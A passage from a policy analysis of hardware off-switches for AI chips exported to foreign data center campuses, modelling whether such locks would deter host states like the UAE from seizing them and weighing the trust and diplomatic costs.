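An off-switch changes the state's decision only if K is between what the chips are worth to it locked and what they are worth unlocked. If K is $300 million, the seizure is profitable even against the strong off-switch, and if K is $5 billion, it is unprofitable even without an off-switch.

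A state that expects many more chips probably has a lot to lose by seizing the ones it hosts. In May 2025 the United States reportedly agreed to let the United Arab Emirates buy up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. By seizing a campus of 100,000 chips, the UAE would risk losing that many every year from G42's share alone. An off-switch would matter most if Washington had already stopped deliveries and imposed sanctions, because the UAE would then have much less left to lose.

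Cutting the license window from 30 days to seven lowers the value of the seizure by about $63 million, a smaller change than the $100 million added by raising p from 30% to 40%. However, dividing V evenly over four years probably understates what the first month is worth to a state that needs the chips for a war or for one particular training run.

A slow unlocking method would reduce r. If engineers spent two years developing a method and another 1.8 years applying it chip by chip, the average chip would be usable again after 2.9 years. If the chips had four years of useful life at the start, r would be about 0.28.

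The expected value also averages two very different outcomes. Against the strong off-switch, the state has a 70% chance of getting only $82 million worth of computing and a 30% chance of getting about $1.1 billion. If K were $500 million, the seizure would lose money on average, but a government that expected to lose power within the year might still take the gamble.

### An authorizer that keeps signing

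The formula leaves out the possibility that the authorizer gives in and keeps licensing a seized campus, in which case the host state would get the full $4 billion. The earlier figures for key-holding arrangements, also invented, put the chance of this at 20% with a single authorizer and 10% with a two-of-three rule. Including it raises the value of seizing the strongly protected campus from $380 million to about $1.1 billion with a single authorizer and about $740 million with a two-of-three rule.

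If K is $1 billion, one authorizer's hesitation is enough to make the seizure profitable. A host state may do better to pressure the authorizer, perhaps by detaining the operator's staff or threatening to close an air base, than to try to bypass the off-switch in the chips.

The exporting government can make a refusal to renew licenses more believable by choosing in advance what happens if it fails to decide. If licenses renew automatically until someone intervenes, the chips keep running while the government hesitates. The alternative is to let the licenses expire unless officials confirm every few weeks that the operator still controls the campus. Requiring confirmation would deter a seizure better, but a distracted government could then shut down an honest operator by accident.

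### Secret and disclosed off-switches

A secret off-switch can't deter a seizure because the host state wouldn't know about it. At best, it would make the chips unusable after they were seized, as a remote lock apparently did with the harvesters taken from Melitopol. An expiring license would be almost impossible to hide, since operators have to install the renewals. A remote shutdown command might stay hidden for longer, but if anyone found it, buyers everywhere would have proof of the kind of hidden control that China only suspected in the H20.

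A disclosed off-switch gives the host state time to prepare. Before seizing the campus, the state could buy a few of the same chips elsewhere, study them for years, and line up engineers and foreign help. Suppose this preparation doubled p to 60% and raised r to 0.9, because the state could start unlocking chips almost immediately. The seizure would then be worth about $1.2 billion before costs, three times the earlier figure.

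The exporter could announce the off-switch and its terms but keep the circuit layout confidential, which would slow the host's preparations to bypass it. But the host would want to inspect the design before buying, at least to check that the mechanism couldn't be used to spy on it or fail at random, and whatever its auditors learned could also help its engineers bypass the switch.

### Seizures for other purposes

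A host state may want the campus as leverage. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes taking something by force from bargaining, which requires making the other side prefer an outcome the bargainer can accept. A government that wants sanctions lifted needs the owner to want the campus back, but doesn't need the chips to work. The owner would still want a locked campus back, since new licenses would restart the chips as soon as the host returned them.

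Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over American technological and economic decisions if much of the US AI industry depended on sites abroad. That leverage comes from the service Americans would lose, which an off-switch would not restore. An off-switch would help the exporter a little in negotiations, because the host state couldn't use the chips while it waited. If their computing is worth $4 billion over four years, the state would forgo about $2.7 million of it a day.

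Some attackers only want the owner to lose the machines. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data center facilities in the Middle East. Brookings reports that Iranian state media claimed the one in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A host state with the same aim could seize a campus just to take it out of service, and an off-switch would not deter it because disabling the chips would achieve that aim.

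An off-switch would lower the chips' resale value because they might never work, but a state with good laboratories might still pay something for them. At an invented price of $3,000 each, about a twentieth of what xAI's reported budget implies for a new H100, 100,000 locked chips would bring in $300 million. That is as much as the host state could expect from unlocking the chips itself in the strong case. Brookings notes that chips like the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, whereas Cerebras's WSE-3, a much larger processor, would be much harder to steal. The host state could also keep or sell the servers' ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, which would work without a license.

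An off-switch wouldn't stop a foreign state from taking the chips apart to study them. But a state would need only a few chips for that and could probably get them from smugglers far more easily than by seizure, so study alone is an unlikely motive.

An off-switch might not deter a coup, because the officers planning it may never think about the campus. They would acquire it along with everything else when they took over the government. *What Deters and Why*, a study of aggression between states by Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, describes the decision to attack as one that often takes shape gradually and messily, and the same is probably true of many coups. The off-switch could still influence what the officers do next. Once they learn that the chips will stop within a week, they have less reason to keep them and more reason to let the operator return.

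### What officials, analysts and Gulf buyers have said

As of early December 2026, no American official or Gulf buyer appears to have publicly proposed disabling chips after a seizure. Analysts have discussed parts of the idea separately.

Just Security's 2025 analysis of the Gulf deals suggested that the Gulf states might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or "even try to seize control of the chips" if they decided that Washington was breaking its promises or that AI had become too important to leave in foreign hands. The American response it describes to a Gulf breach is to withdraw or limit export licenses, which would stop new deliveries but leave the installed chips running.

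*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports the mechanism itself, suggesting that chips might need regular cryptographic signatures from the "compute provider" to keep operating. It compares this to deactivating a lost or stolen iPhone, and also proposes that chips lock themselves if someone tampers with them. But it presents these measures mainly as protection against smuggling and unauthorized use.

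*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* states that the signal to a diverted batch of chips "could and would be switched off". It is reasonable to expect the exporter to do this to a smuggled batch, since the shutdown harms nobody the exporter cares about. The exporter is less certain to cut off a campus in an allied country, where it also has troops to protect and customers to keep.

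Gulf buyers have offered to monitor their American chips. In October 2025, G42 said it had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely (Semafor, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). In February 2026, it announced a system to track the American chips in its data centers, which it says will verify where the hardware is, who physically controls it and what authorized users do with it (The Circuit, *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for economic affairs, said the approach could be "unprecedented" and give Washington confidence that nobody could divert or misuse the chips, The Circuit reported.

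That system addresses the American fear that chips in the Gulf will end up serving China. It would be much less useful if the UAE took control of an American company's machines, because the chips would still be at their declared address and a company backed by the UAE government would control the monitoring equipment. G42 presents itself as a partner that has already earned trust. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes its chief executive, Peng Xiao, as saying in January 2026 that the company had spent more than two years establishing a "solid track record" with American firms. G42 might therefore take a request for an off-switch as an accusation.

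Brookings began a nine-month research project in August 2026 on which AI facilities can safely be located abroad and under what conditions. It plans to examine technical, contractual and diplomatic ways to reduce the risks, so the project may cover off-switches.

### What the exporter would lose in trust

Giving an authorizer more freedom to shut down a campus makes the off-switch a stronger deterrent to seizure, but it also gives the host more reason to fear a shutdown during an ordinary dispute. A promise to use the off-switch only after a seizure might not bind the next president.

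Even a host with no plan to seize the chips would have a reason to learn how to unlock them, as insurance against a wrongful shutdown. If it succeeded, it would also have removed much of the deterrent to seizing them. An exporter that used the off-switch once in a trade dispute could therefore weaken it as a deterrent everywhere, because every other host would start looking for a way around it.

Weekly licenses would also worry lenders. Discussing an April 2027 horizon for G42's access to American chips, the technology news site The Next Web argues that no operator can finance a multi-gigawatt project on access that it has to earn repeatedly. Ownership appeals to G42 because it avoids renewals, but weekly licenses would require them even for chips the company owned outright. A bank would have to consider what its collateral would be worth if the authorizer didn't sign a renewal. A guarantee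 of compensation for a wrongful shutdown might reassure the bank, but the exporter or the chipmaker would have to pay for it.

Buyers have responded to conditions milder than an off-switch. War on the Rocks describes how the 2023 US executive order on AI led to extra disclosures and reviews for foreign customers of American cloud companies. This made local computing more attractive in the Gulf, where governments already preferred to keep their data at home. An off-switch would be a much greater imposition, and buyers could not avoid it by hosting the machines locally.

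To avoid an off-switch, a host country would need another supplier. For Saudi Arabia and the UAE, China remains a viable alternative in AI infrastructure, according to *If Compute is the New Oil* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. China's chips are less advanced but face looser export restrictions. But the quantities reported in 2025 were small. Just Security noted that a planned deployment in Malaysia, the first of Huawei's AI chips outside China, involved only 3,000 chips. Huawei's manufacturer was expected to produce about 400,000 AI chips that year for all customers, fewer than the UAE alone could buy from Nvidia under the reported deal.

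On those figures, a country that wanted 100,000 advanced chips in 2025 had to accept American terms or wait. Chinese production will probably grow, and no chip with a strong off-switch is likely to be on sale before about 2029. Ansari similarly argues that hardware controls in general depend on a few companies dominating manufacturing and may take years to develop while that dominance erodes. By the time Washington could offer a campus with a reliable off-switch, some hosts might have a reasonable alternative without one.

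### Riskier exports and exports otherwise refused

An exporter that trusts an off-switch may send chips to countries it would otherwise have considered too risky. Suppose Washington approves a campus in a country with a one-in-five chance of seizing it. On the earlier values, the expected loss of computing to a hostile government is worth about $76 million if the off-switch is strong, but $535 million, seven times as much, if it turns out to be weak. The expected loss would have been zero if Washington had refused the export.

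Supporters of hardware controls see the same effect as an advantage. O'Gara and colleagues argue that governments might not need such broad export controls if they could locate chips and deactivate those that reached forbidden countries. Companies could then keep selling to countries that the US government might otherwise restrict for fear of smuggling. But O'Gara and colleagues add that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before removing existing controls, and would probably want other defenses as well.

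rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, offers a cautious version of this bargain. Under a Biden-era rule, a company in many countries could have imported up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year without an export license. Burga would lower the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features, which could include location checks and offline licenses. Even if someone defeated those features, no more chips would have been exported than the old rule allowed. The Trump administration has since dropped that rule, but the principle of offering locked chips within an existing limit would work under others.

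The certification would also require that tampering be detectable or hard, for example because its cost rose with the number of chips. This would favor designs that an attacker has to defeat one chip at a time. Burga would rely on such features for sales to allies and neutral countries, but not to China or Russia, because a determined government that held the chips might get around them. A seizure makes that distinction unreliable, since a neutral country that seizes the chips becomes a hostile government that holds them. An exporter should therefore judge the off-switch for a large campus by how well it would withstand a hostile host, even if the host is currently friendly.

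The bargain also depends on Washington being willing to refuse to export chips. In July 2026 the Trump administration lifted its ban on chip exports to the UAE, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, objected that this would worsen the chip shortage and slow AI development in the United States. As far as is publicly known, the conditions did not include an off-switch. To persuade the UAE to accept one now, Washington would have to offer something more, such as larger quantities, earlier deliveries or a longer guarantee of supply.

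A strong off-switch could make it reasonable to sell chips to a country that Washington still refuses to supply, especially if the first shipment were small and later ones depended on how well the mechanism resisted attack. If researchers then found a serious flaw, the exporter could cancel the later shipments, but it couldn't recall the chips already installed. *The Closing Window* warns that once AI hardware has spread widely, reversing the spread may be effectively impossible.
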